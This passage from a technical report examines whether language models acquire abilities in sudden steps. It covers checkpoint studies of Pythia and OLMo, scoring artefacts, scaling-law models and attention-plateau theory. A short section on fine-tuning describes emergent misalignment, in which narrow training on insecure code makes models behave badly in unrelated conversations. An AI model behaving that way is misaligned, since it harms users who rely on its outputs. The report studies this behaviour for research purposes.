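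In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) report another regular order, in which models learn word forms before word meanings. Within the first 100 million tokens, or about 48 steps, the Pythia models began to give correct forms, such as "I love books", a higher probability than incorrect ones, such as "I love book". The gap levelled off after 1 to 10 billion tokens, when the correct forms were roughly 30 times as probable. The vectors for words settled only after 100 billion tokens in Pythia, and after about 2 trillion in OLMo-3 7B.

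The evidence is weaker for meaning than for form. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured how similar a word's vector was to its final version, but this similarity is always highest at the last checkpoint, whether or not the model has learned what the word means. Words will therefore tend to appear to settle later in a longer run.

### Models with seven billion weights or more

There is little evidence on sudden changes in larger models, partly because their checkpoints are far apart. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo-3 7B has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, has one about every 210 billion. If induction heads form at the same token counts in these models as in those of Olsson and colleagues, they finish forming by the second OLMo-3 checkpoint and long before the first Apertus one. *What do Language Models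 Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which nine models with up to 13 billion weights learn skills, but it uses only about 20 checkpoints for each model, which may be enough to find an order but not to see how abruptly a skill appears.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has the same difficulty. It tests whether OLMo-2 models copy a label that occurs twice in the prompt and withhold labels when each occurs only once. The model with 1 billion weights could already copy at its first tested checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens, and so could the model with 7 billion weights at its first, after 42 billion. On prompts without a repeated label, the smaller model still gave a label 60% of the time after 315 billion tokens, and 13% of the time after 839 billion. The paper tests no checkpoint in the 250,000 steps between these two, so the change could have been sudden or gradual.

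OLMo-2 7B slowly got better at writing how-to instructions during its main training phase. Its score on *How2Bench*, a test from *How2Everything* (2026), was 0.09 at step 9,000, 4.74 at step 93,000, 7.10 at step 187,000 and 10.43 at the end of that phase. The score then more than doubled to 22.29 in *midtraining*, a shorter phase with a different mix of data. The jump coincides with this change of data, so it isn't evidence that the model would have improved suddenly without it. The overall score also covers many procedures, some of which the model may have learned suddenly.

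Large models can also lose an ability late in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes how OLMo-3 and Apertus models with 7 to 70 billion weights switch back and forth between memorised patterns and in-context learning. One test reverses the labels in the prompt's examples, so that praise counts as negative and criticism as positive. A model can then follow either the examples or the usual meaning of the labels. OLMo-3 32B generalised better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. In the idealised attention model, by contrast, a layer keeps every direction it has learned. If abilities come and go like this, the first successful checkpoint doesn't establish when a model acquired an ability for good.

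### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If the dataset contains a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, the model can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises two earlier findings about when misalignment appears during fine-tuning. In one, models from several families learned internal directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In the other, by Arnold and Lörch (2025), the size of the gradient peaked well before the behaviour changed. In BERT, too, a signal from inside the training process preceded the change in behaviour.

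The first finding comes from *rank-one* fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two trained vectors to a weight matrix. Products of trained weights can cause a plateau and a drop even in the two-weight network, so the method may have contributed to the step. Fine-tuning all the weights might give a different result.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. None of the studies above follows an attention head or any other mechanism through this kind of training. There is a simple reason to expect sudden changes in behaviour, though. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a single trainable number, and receives a reward of 1 for each success. If $\theta$ follows the gradient of the average reward, then

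$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2 (1 - p)^2$$

A model that starts with a 1% success rate takes about 108 units of time to reach 50%, and spends 95 of them below 10%. It learns slowly at first because it rarely succeeds and so rarely gets a reward. This plateau can occur without a saddle point or a new attention head, so a sudden rise in reward is weak evidence that a new mechanism has formed.

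## Can the measurement create steps, or hide them?

Researchers judge whether an ability appears suddenly by a score they choose. They also choose which checkpoints to test and how to draw the time axis. Each of these choices can make a gradual change look like a jump. But averaging the loss over a whole text can hide real jumps.

### All-or-nothing scores

The best-known argument that sudden abilities are artefacts comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* It answers the claim of Wei and colleagues that some abilities are missing in small models and present in large ones. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

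| Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as per-token accuracy rises, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. A small gain in per-token accuracy raises the all-or-nothing score over 400 times as much when accuracy is near 0.98 as when it is near 0.50. Errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but treating them as independent gives curves much like the published ones.

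They tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many token edits were needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model performed above chance. Small tests can easily miss this, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

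The pattern also holds in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent there appeared under two scores. One was exact match, and the other, used for multiple-choice tasks, gave credit only if the model's most probable option was correct. LaMDA's apparent jumps on the multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also created new "emergent" abilities in image networks. The average error of networks that reconstruct images fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen threshold rose abruptly.

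All these comparisons are between models of different sizes. The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test that case. They also don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

Their formula also limits how much the scoring can explain. With a per-token loss of $\ell = -\ln p$, the all-or-nothing score is $e^{-L\ell}$. It rises from 10% to 90% as $L\ell$ falls from 2.30 to 0.105, so the per-token loss has to fall 22-fold. A longer answer delays the rise but doesn't change this ratio. If the per-token loss is inversely proportional to model size, the rise takes a 22-fold increase in size. That would still look like a jump in the GPT-3 experiment, because the two largest models have 6.7 and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold difference. But if the loss is inversely proportional to training time, all-or-nothing scoring can't make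 the rise happen within a single doubling of training time unless the per-token loss falls unusually fast.

### Top-ranked answers and mixed questions

Accuracy on a test that counts only the top-ranked token can also jump while the probabilities change slowly, and the jump is sharper when the prompts are more alike. Suppose the right token's score minus the highest wrong token's score rises by 1 every 1,000 steps on every prompt. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% in about 260 steps. With a standard deviation of 2, it takes about 5,100 steps. The model learns equally fast in both cases, so a test made of near-identical questions can make the change look sudden when a more varied test wouldn't.

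*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that an average over easy and hard questions can also mislead, by staying flat and then rising suddenly. Suppose accuracy on the easy half falls from 90% to 70% while accuracy on the hard half rises from 10% to 30%. The average stays at 50%. If the easy half then recovers to 90% while the hard half rises to 50%, the average climbs to 70%. Accuracy on the hard half rose steadily throughout, so the plateau appears only in the average.

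### Checkpoints too far apart

If a change takes $w$ steps and the checkpoints are $\Delta$ steps apart, the chance that a checkpoint falls within the change is $w/\Delta$, or 1 if the change is longer than the gap. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in most of the Pythia run, so the chance is 5% for a change that takes 50 steps and 90% for one that takes 900.

Several seeds can help to tell the two apart even without extra checkpoints. If the change starts at a random time in each of ten runs but always takes equally long, about nine runs should have a checkpoint partway through a 900-step change. For a 50-step change, most likely none or one would. The number of runs with an intermediate score is therefore a rough measure of how long the change takes.

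### What a logarithmic time axis does

Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of time takes up the same distance. This makes early training easier to see but compresses later training. For example, if a score rises at a constant rate from 0% to 100% over 100,000 steps, it is only 0.3% at step 316, the middle of a logarithmic axis that begins at step 1. The rise from 10% to 90% takes up only about the last fifth of the axis, so the steady increase looks like a long plateau followed by a late surge.

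A commenter on Järviniemi's LessWrong post *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024) makes a similar point. Singular learning theory is the branch of Bayesian statistics behind the local learning coefficient, and the post led to a discussion of whether its "phase transitions" are useful for understanding training. One participant expected most transitions to take relatively few training steps. The commenter replied that all known ones seem to span a fairly large share of training on a logarithmic scale, perhaps more than 5%. The claim is informal. The commenter put a question mark after the figure, counted anything with an S-shaped loss curve as a phase transition, and excluded extreme cases such as tiny models trained for an extremely long time.

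In a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, 5% of the logarithmic axis covers a 1.8-fold increase in time. A change that began at step 1,000 would take at least 800 steps, and one that began at step 50,000 would take about 40,000, or 28% of the run. Few people would call the later change sudden on a linear axis.

The percentage also depends on the unit of training time. A doubling of training time covers 5.8% of a logarithmic axis measured in Pythia's steps, but only 2.6% of one measured in its tokens, because the token axis starts at the first token instead of the first step.

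Saddle-to-saddle dynamics can still produce a change that looks wide on a logarithmic axis. In the network with two weights in a row, starting from 0.001, training time grows by a factor of 1.75 while a component of strength 3 goes from 10% to 90% learned, and by a factor of 1.94 for a component of strength 1. The two rises are almost equally wide on a logarithmic axis, although the weaker component takes three times as long. For a run as long as Pythia's, each rise covers close to the commenter's 5% of that axis. The theory therefore allows learning in steps even when the later drops are slow in absolute terms.

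### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Several researchers have replied to Schaeffer and colleagues by repeating their measurements with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) does this for checkpoints saved during training. It uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Performance stayed at chance until the model's pre-training loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. Using the probability of the correct option or the Brier score as the measure did not remove the threshold.

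This is evidence against the idea that all such thresholds come from counting right answers. But the threshold is a value of the loss, not a moment in training. The loss falls slowly late in training, so an improvement that is quick as a function of loss could still take a large part of the run.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses a continuous score that stays close to exact match. For each answer, it takes the loss on the worst token:

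$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_i \, \ell_i(x)$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of answer $x$, and $X$ is the set of test questions. As with exact match, one bad token is enough to give an answer a bad score, but this score has no threshold. Transformers that had to add longer numbers than they trained on still fell into two groups, one with good scores and one with bad scores, with few in between, so scoring alone doesn't explain the split. However, a split between runs only shows that they reached different solutions. It doesn't show how quickly any run reached its solution.

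*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that the reorganisation is real because several continuous measures jumped at the same time, including word length, vocabulary growth and KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This agreement makes the jump less likely to be an artefact of any one measure. But the measures aren't independent, since a model that starts to produce real words will change both its word lengths and its vocabulary. The timing of the jumps is also known only to within the gap between checkpoints, so closely spaced checkpoints make the argument stronger.

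The evidence is clearer in small transformers, because researchers can record the training loss, which is continuous, at every step. The plateau that Gopalani and Hu found in transformers learning to add neighbouring numbers therefore can't come from a threshold, a long gap between checkpoints or a logarithmic axis. The evidence from language models is coarser. For example, the sudden rise in Pythia's probability of copying a string was measured at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

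A continuous score can still distort the shape of a change. Suppose a model's probability for the right token is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, and training raises $\theta$ evenly from −10 to 10 over 10,000 steps. The probability stays below 1% until step 2,700, then goes from 10% to 90% between steps 3,900 and 6,100. The loss, $-\ln p$, starts falling at once and drops from 10 to 4.6 by the time the probability reaches 1%. Plotting the probability therefore shows a plateau and a jump, while plotting the loss shows steady progress from the start. A probability that stays "near zero" for most of training may have grown many times over during that period.

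### When the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to continuous measures because a jump that depends on the score can still matter in practice. People who use a model to write code want to know whether the program works, and partial credit for correct tokens is of little help. Many such tasks also have no obvious continuous measure. Researchers may find one only after they have seen the jump, when it is too late to predict it.

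This objection is fair if the claim is about behaviour. With ten-token answers, a model does go from mostly wrong to mostly right as its per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95. But a sudden change in behaviour is not evidence of a sudden change in the mechanism, because the model may have been improving at a constant rate.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

The total loss of a language model usually falls smoothly, apart from small bumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation in which the smooth curve consists entirely of jumps. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or *quanta*, such as a fact or a simple algorithm. The model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that need quantum number $k$ follows a power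 law:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the second quantum would be useful a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

Suppose each prediction needs only one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the prediction by the same amount every time. After the model has learned the first $n$ quanta, the loss that it could still remove is proportional to the frequency of all the others. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

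$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\, dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

To get a curve over training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$, because rare quanta get a weaker training signal. Then the number learned by time $t$ grows as $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the remaining loss falls as

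$$L(t) - L_\infty \propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, learning ten times as many quanta takes 25 times as long and reduces the remaining loss by a factor of 2.5. The jump from learning the $n$th quantum removes about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining loss. For the hundredth quantum that is 0.4%, which would be hard to see on a noisy loss curve.

The model also gives a power law in network size. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, a network twice as large holds twice as many quanta, and the remaining loss falls as the size to the power $-\alpha$.

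Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets these assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one the network must determine whether an odd number of three particular bits, out of 100, are 1. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the training examples and the rarest about 0.006%. When a ReLU network with one hidden layer was trained with Adam, its loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the formula predicts, so its curve hid hundreds of steps.

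Michaud and colleagues' evidence for language models is much more tentative. They measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens became predictable at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes. They call the first kind *monogenic*, after traits that depend on one gene, and the second *polygenic*. If most predictions need several quanta, a model that learns in jumps could still improve gradually on a single token. But the idea is then hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to any falling curve.

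*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a similar model without the jumps. Networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one by one, and the loss still follows a power law.

### The same sum for linear attention

The following derivation of the total loss in linear attention with very many components is this report's own. It uses the simplest case of the model that Zhang and colleagues solved, where contexts are long and each direction has its own rank-one head. All heads start at the same size and are already aligned with their directions, so the time to learn direction $d$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_d^2$.

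Let the strengths follow a power law, $\lambda_d \propto d^{-a}$, with $a$ above 1 so that the total loss is finite. Direction $d$ then takes a time proportional to $d^{2a}$, which means that the number of directions learned by time $t$ is $m \propto t^{1/(2a)}$. The remaining loss is the sum of the strengths not yet learned:

$$L(t) \approx \sum_{d>m} \lambda_d \propto m^{-(a-1)} \propto t^{-(a-1)/(2a)}$$

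For $a = 2$, the strengths are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the drops come at times 1, 16, 81 and 256. The first drop removes 61% of the loss and would be obvious, but the hundredth removes about 1% of the remaining loss. On a plot that covers many drops, the curve follows $t^{-1/4}$ apart from a few visible steps at the start.

A network that learns without plateaus can produce the same curve. Take ordinary linear regression with a single layer of weights, where the inputs have variances $\lambda_d$ and the correct weights are equally large on average in all directions. Gradient descent reduces the error along every direction from the first step, and direction $d$ contributes $\lambda_d e^{-2\lambda_d t/\tau}$ to the loss. Since most of this error has gone after a time proportional to $1/\lambda_d$, the total falls as $t^{-(a-1)/a}$. The exponent in all three cases can be 1/4:

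| Model | How it learns one component | Loss that remains | Exponent is 1/4 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | In one jump | $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | $\alpha = 1/3$ |
| Linear attention, rank-one heads | Plateau, then a drop | $t^{-(a-1)/(2a)}$ | $a = 2$ |
| Single-layer linear regression | Gradually from the start | $t^{-(a-1)/a}$ | $a = 4/3$ |

A smooth total loss is therefore not evidence for or against learning in steps. We could use the exponent to tell these cases apart only if we knew the strengths of the components independently, which nobody does for ordinary text.

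Averaging over seeds hides steps too. If ten runs each acquire an ability within 100 training steps, but at times spread over 10,000 training steps, their average score climbs over the whole 10,000. Lining the runs up at the moment of change before averaging avoids this.

### Looking for jumps under a smooth loss

One way to find any steps that the total loss hides is to split it up. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss by example and by direction of change in the weights, using a three-stage method called POLCA.

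It begins by choosing the directions. At regular points in training, the method finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out those already chosen. It then calculates how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each example. If $b$ is a direction and the weights move by $\Delta w$ between checkpoints, the contribution to the loss on example $x$ is approximately

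$$\left(b \cdot \nabla L(x)\right)\left(b \cdot \Delta w\right)$$

plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, where the slopes of the loss are −2 and +1. The contributions are −0.2 and +0.1, so the loss on this example falls by only 0.1, and part of the improvement is invisible in the total. Adding up the contributions over training gives one curve per example and direction. In the last stage, an algorithm groups examples whose curves along a given direction have a similar shape, and leaves out those that fit no group.

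They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They took measurements on 5,000 output digits every 20 training steps. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as tens or hundreds, but not by whether the answer needed a carried 1. At most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. Along one of the POLCA directions, 97% of the digits in one group did.

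The second model had 40 million weights and was trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the loss overall, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted mostly of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups changed abruptly along a direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

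### Could the method find groups in noise?

The group with 97% carries is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each group in the arithmetic experiment had to contain at least 150 digits. Even if half of all digits involved a carry, the share of carries in random groups of 150 would have a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points. The method found a real difference between examples, but that doesn't establish that the model learned to carry suddenly. Random directions also gave a group with 90% carries, so much of the information comes from how individual examples respond to training, regardless of which directions are used.

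The evidence for sudden change is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the point of greatest acceleration, as in the BERT study. They call it hidden if the average date within a group comes after step 1,000, by which time the total loss has flattened. In the arithmetic model, 35.5% of the groups met this criterion. But in curves of pure noise, the point of greatest acceleration is equally likely to fall anywhere in the run of 10,000 steps, so a group of them would have an average date around step 5,000 and would count as a hidden breakthrough.

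In a comparison using random directions, only 3.1% of the groups passed the test, so passing isn't automatic. In a second comparison, which built the directions from the same checkpoints in shuffled order, 30.4% passed, almost as many as with the real order. This suggests that using directions of sharp curvature matters, but the order in which they are collected hardly does.

The method also removes every example whose loss rises along the direction being analyzed, which was nearly half of the digits on average and just over half of the Wikipedia tokens. This can create the appearance of learning. Random walks selected because they end lower than they began will fall steadily on average, even though nothing has been learned. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report running the whole procedure on curves without structure, which would directly show how many groups, breakthroughs and simple grammatical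 descriptions to expect by chance.

The method is hard to use on larger models because it needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that take less compute to find might work, since other choices of direction recovered carries almost as well. There is no similar way to avoid frequent checkpoints.

### What would make a claim of discreteness credible

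A credible claim that an ability appeared suddenly needs a score without a threshold, measured on more than one scale. For a prompt with one right answer, researchers can record the probability and log-probability of both that answer and the strongest wrong one. If the right answer's log-probability rises steadily for most of training, a jump in its probability is weak evidence about the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and removing worked examples from them. Removing the examples checks whether the model has a new skill or has only become better at inferring the task from them.

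The change should also span enough checkpoints for its shape to be measured. After finding a change between two checkpoints, a researcher can train again from the earlier one and save the weights every few steps, provided the optimiser's state and the order of the data are available. A plot against ordinary training time would then show how long the change took. Reporting the share of the total change that fell within the fastest 5% of training would also help. This share is 5% for an even climb and close to 100% for an abrupt jump.

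Any automatic search for jumps needs a comparison with smooth curves that have the same amount of noise and the same checkpoint spacing. The search should repeat every stage on these curves, including removing examples and choosing the best groups. It also needs several seeds, each with its own curve, because a jump in a single run could be a brief instability.

These measurements could show that a score or a loss changes abruptly, but a claim about a new mechanism needs more evidence. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) proposes a definition that includes the mechanism. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve this way at the same time, and the model learns a structure in the data that the ability depends on. Progress on the structure must also accompany progress on the ability.

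Testing the last condition requires measuring the structure separately, for example by tracking how much attention a head gives to the right tokens. If this attention grows gradually and the score jumps later, only the behaviour changed in a step. If both jump together, researchers can test whether blocking the structure during training removes the jump, or whether supplying it makes the jump come earlier. They have done such experiments with grammatical attention in BERT and the parts of the induction circuit.

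## What sets the time of a step, and can it be predicted?

In linear attention with rank-one heads, the time before a head learns a component of strength $\lambda$ scales as $1/\lambda^2$ and is inversely proportional to the head's initial size. Nobody can calculate this time for a language model, because the strengths of the components of text are unknown. Researchers have instead measured how the timing changes with things they can control, such as sequence length, data variety and the random seed.

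### Why evenly spread attention slows learning

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated how long softmax attention takes to find one relevant token among many. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers, and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix $W^*$. The model computes

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t$$

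where $\alpha_t$ is the share of attention on token $t$. The model has to learn the matrix $W$ and also learn to attend only to the last token. There are no keys or queries, and each position has just one trainable score.

At first, all scores are equal and the last token gets $1/T$ of the attention. With 512 tokens, that is 0.2%, so $W$ gets a very weak signal and learns slowly. The scores get no signal while $W$ is zero, because it makes no difference where the model attends. $W$ therefore has to improve first, and then $W$ and the attention speed up each other's learning.

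Let $w$ measure how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$, and let $\Delta$ be the last token's score minus that of any other token. Both start at zero, and near the start they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + \Delta}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

From this, Zucchet and colleagues estimate the time until the loss has fallen by a share $\varepsilon$:

$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{2} \ln\left(2\varepsilon\, T\sqrt{d}\right)$$

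In simulations, the plateau length grew as $T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, which is almost exactly $T\sqrt{d}$. The logarithm is missing because it comes from treating the feedback as linear, whereas softmax makes it exponential. Zucchet and colleagues don't do the calculation without this simplification, but it is short. During the plateau, $1 + \Delta$ becomes $e^{\Delta}$ in the first equation, and $w$ becomes $w e^{\Delta}$ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives $\Delta = w^2/2$, so the plateau lasts about

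$$T\sqrt{d} \int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\, dw = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; T\sqrt{d} \approx 1.25\, T\sqrt{d}$$

For $T = 4{,}096$ and $d = 64$, this is about 41,000 units of time. The curve that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives 44,000. Their formula gives about 180,000 for the time the loss takes to fall by 80%, which they use to mark the end of the plateau. The formula captures how the plateau grows but overestimates its length by a factor of about four.

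The model leaves this plateau even though all its weights start at exactly zero, which is a saddle point in linear attention. An ordinary transformer computes attention scores as products of keys and queries, so the initial weights should affect the timing again, as Yüksel and colleagues found.

### Why repetition shortens the plateau

If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, it gets $B$ times as much attention from the start, and the plateau shrinks to $T\sqrt{d}/B$. In simulations, four copies cut the plateau to a quarter of its length, as the formula predicts.

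Repetition across sequences also helps. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with one particular vector in a share $p$ of the training sequences. The model quickly learns what to do with this vector, which gives the attention scores a useful signal early on. Once attention has moved to the right position, the model learns the rest of $W$ faster too. The plateau length is then proportional to

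$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, the plateau is about a quarter as long as without repetition. It is shorter even when the test contains no repeated vectors. But the advantage is temporary, because the model gets less training on everything else and takes longer to finish learning.

### How well the formula carries over to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a version of the task in which the position of the relevant token varies and an extra input marks it. They also tested *associative recall*, a standard task for induction heads. The prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to give the second. Here the number of pairs takes the place of $T$, and the size of the vocabulary takes the place of $d$. From their fitted curves, one can work out what doubling each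 quantity does to the plateau:

| Model and task | Effect of doubling $T$, or the number of pairs | Effect of doubling $d$, or the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | × 1.5 | × 2.5 |
| One-layer transformer, SGD | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
| Transformer on associative recall | × 4.8 | × 1.7 |

Longer sequences and more varied data delayed the drop in every case, but by different amounts. Each curve fits its own experiment closely, but the simplified model could not have predicted the transformers' curves. The $1/\lambda^2$ rule doesn't predict them either. Each direction of these inputs has a variance of $1/d$, so under the rule, doubling $d$ would quadruple the wait before the drop. This comparison is loose because the rule comes from a task in which the correct matrix changes with every prompt.

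The number of pairs has a large effect, perhaps because an induction circuit needs two attention patterns. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that each pattern adds to the delay, and they found that the two form together in a single transition. Repeating the relevant pair within the prompt made the transition happen up to four times sooner, and using some tokens more often across prompts made it happen up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent answer, that failed on prompts without repetition.

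More heads did not shorten the plateau in these experiments. According to the fitted curve, going from one head to eight would lengthen it by about 40%, although Zucchet and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate for each size. This conflicts with Baherwani and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn attention patterns sooner because they have more heads that could learn them.

### Waiting until the data connect

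A step can also come late because the model hasn't yet seen enough data to infer a general rule. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* tests this idea with transformers trained on an artificial language. The language's sentences combine 900 entities with 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A man can be tall, for example, but a telephone can't. Each entity occurs with only a random 15% of the properties in its class.

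The transformers learned the grammar within about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards they became better at putting scrambled sentences in order. They took longest to learn which descriptions suit which entities. After roughly 10,000 steps, their accuracy on this task began to rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and reached 30 to 35%. A model that only memorized its training pairs would get at most 20%.

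Suppose the training text contains "tall man", "tall lawyer" and "stoic man". A model could infer that "stoic lawyer" is acceptable too, because the man and the lawyer share a property. If we draw a line between every entity and property that have occurred together, the question is when most of them become connected. Let $p$ be the share of possible pairs seen so far, $E$ the number of entities and $K$ the number of properties. Each entity then has about $pK$ properties, and each property has about $pE$ entities. A connected cluster keeps growing if the product of these numbers is above 1, which gives the threshold

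$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

At this threshold, the model has seen $p_c E K = \sqrt{EK}$ pairs. If new pairs arrive at a steady rate and $E$ stays fixed, the transition should come at a time proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of properties should double that time. Physicists call this second-order transition *percolation*.

When the researchers varied the number of descriptive properties, $K$, the turning points in the accuracy curves for descriptions lined up once they divided training time by $\sqrt{K}$. The times for grammar and verbs didn't change, as one would expect. But the time needed to learn to unscramble descriptive sentences grew as $K^{1.5}$, which the researchers don't explain. At that rate, quadrupling the number of properties would make this take eight times as long.

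The theory predicts how the time of the transition changes, but not the time itself. A class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties reaches the threshold after about 400 pairs, far fewer than the roughly 24,000 pairs per class in the language. Calculating the training step of the transition would also require knowing how many examples the transformer needs to learn a pair.

### Same training, different outcomes

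Runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The share of runs that succeeded grew gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success, so someone who trained one model of each size would probably see a sudden new ability.

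They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They made 80 copies, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. When 10% of the data were questions, one group of runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format, and the other group scored at or above chance (25%). With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero, and with more than 20%, all of them learned the format. Across runs, the distribution of the loss on the MMLU answers also had two peaks, whereas that of the loss on the training data had only one. You therefore can't tell from a run's average loss which group it belongs to.

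More training might not help the failed runs, because they seem to have settled on another solution. It would help if random timing had produced the split, but the transformers that learned addition had already converged on numbers of the training length. In another experiment, six-layer transformers learned to turn statements into questions. Most of them applied the correct grammatical rule every time, while some consistently followed a simpler rule based on word order.

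The fifty Pythia runs look much more regular. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights, such as their average size, to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. In the runs with 160 million weights, the first change of state always came at step 2,000, and the second came at step 18,000, give or take 800. But in the runs with 410 million weights, the timing of the first change varied by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two outlier runs.

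These statistics average over millions of weights, so they can be regular even if a particular head forms at a random time. They also give little warning. The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final scores reliably.

### Does random timing contradict the theory?

In the idealised attention models, the exact time of each step depends on the random initial weights, because the delay before a rank-one head learns a direction is inversely proportional to the head's initial size along that direction. In a real head, this size could vary a lot between seeds even if the total size of the weights hardly varies.

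Suppose each head's initial size along the right direction is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the head with the largest value learns the component. With a single head, the slowest tenth of runs wait at least 13 times as long as the fastest tenth. With 16 heads, that factor falls to 1.8, and the typical wait is a third as long. So random initial weights alone can make waits vary widely, and in this calculation larger models learn earlier and more predictably. If the weights grew exponentially instead, the wait would depend only on the logarithm of the initial size and would vary much less.

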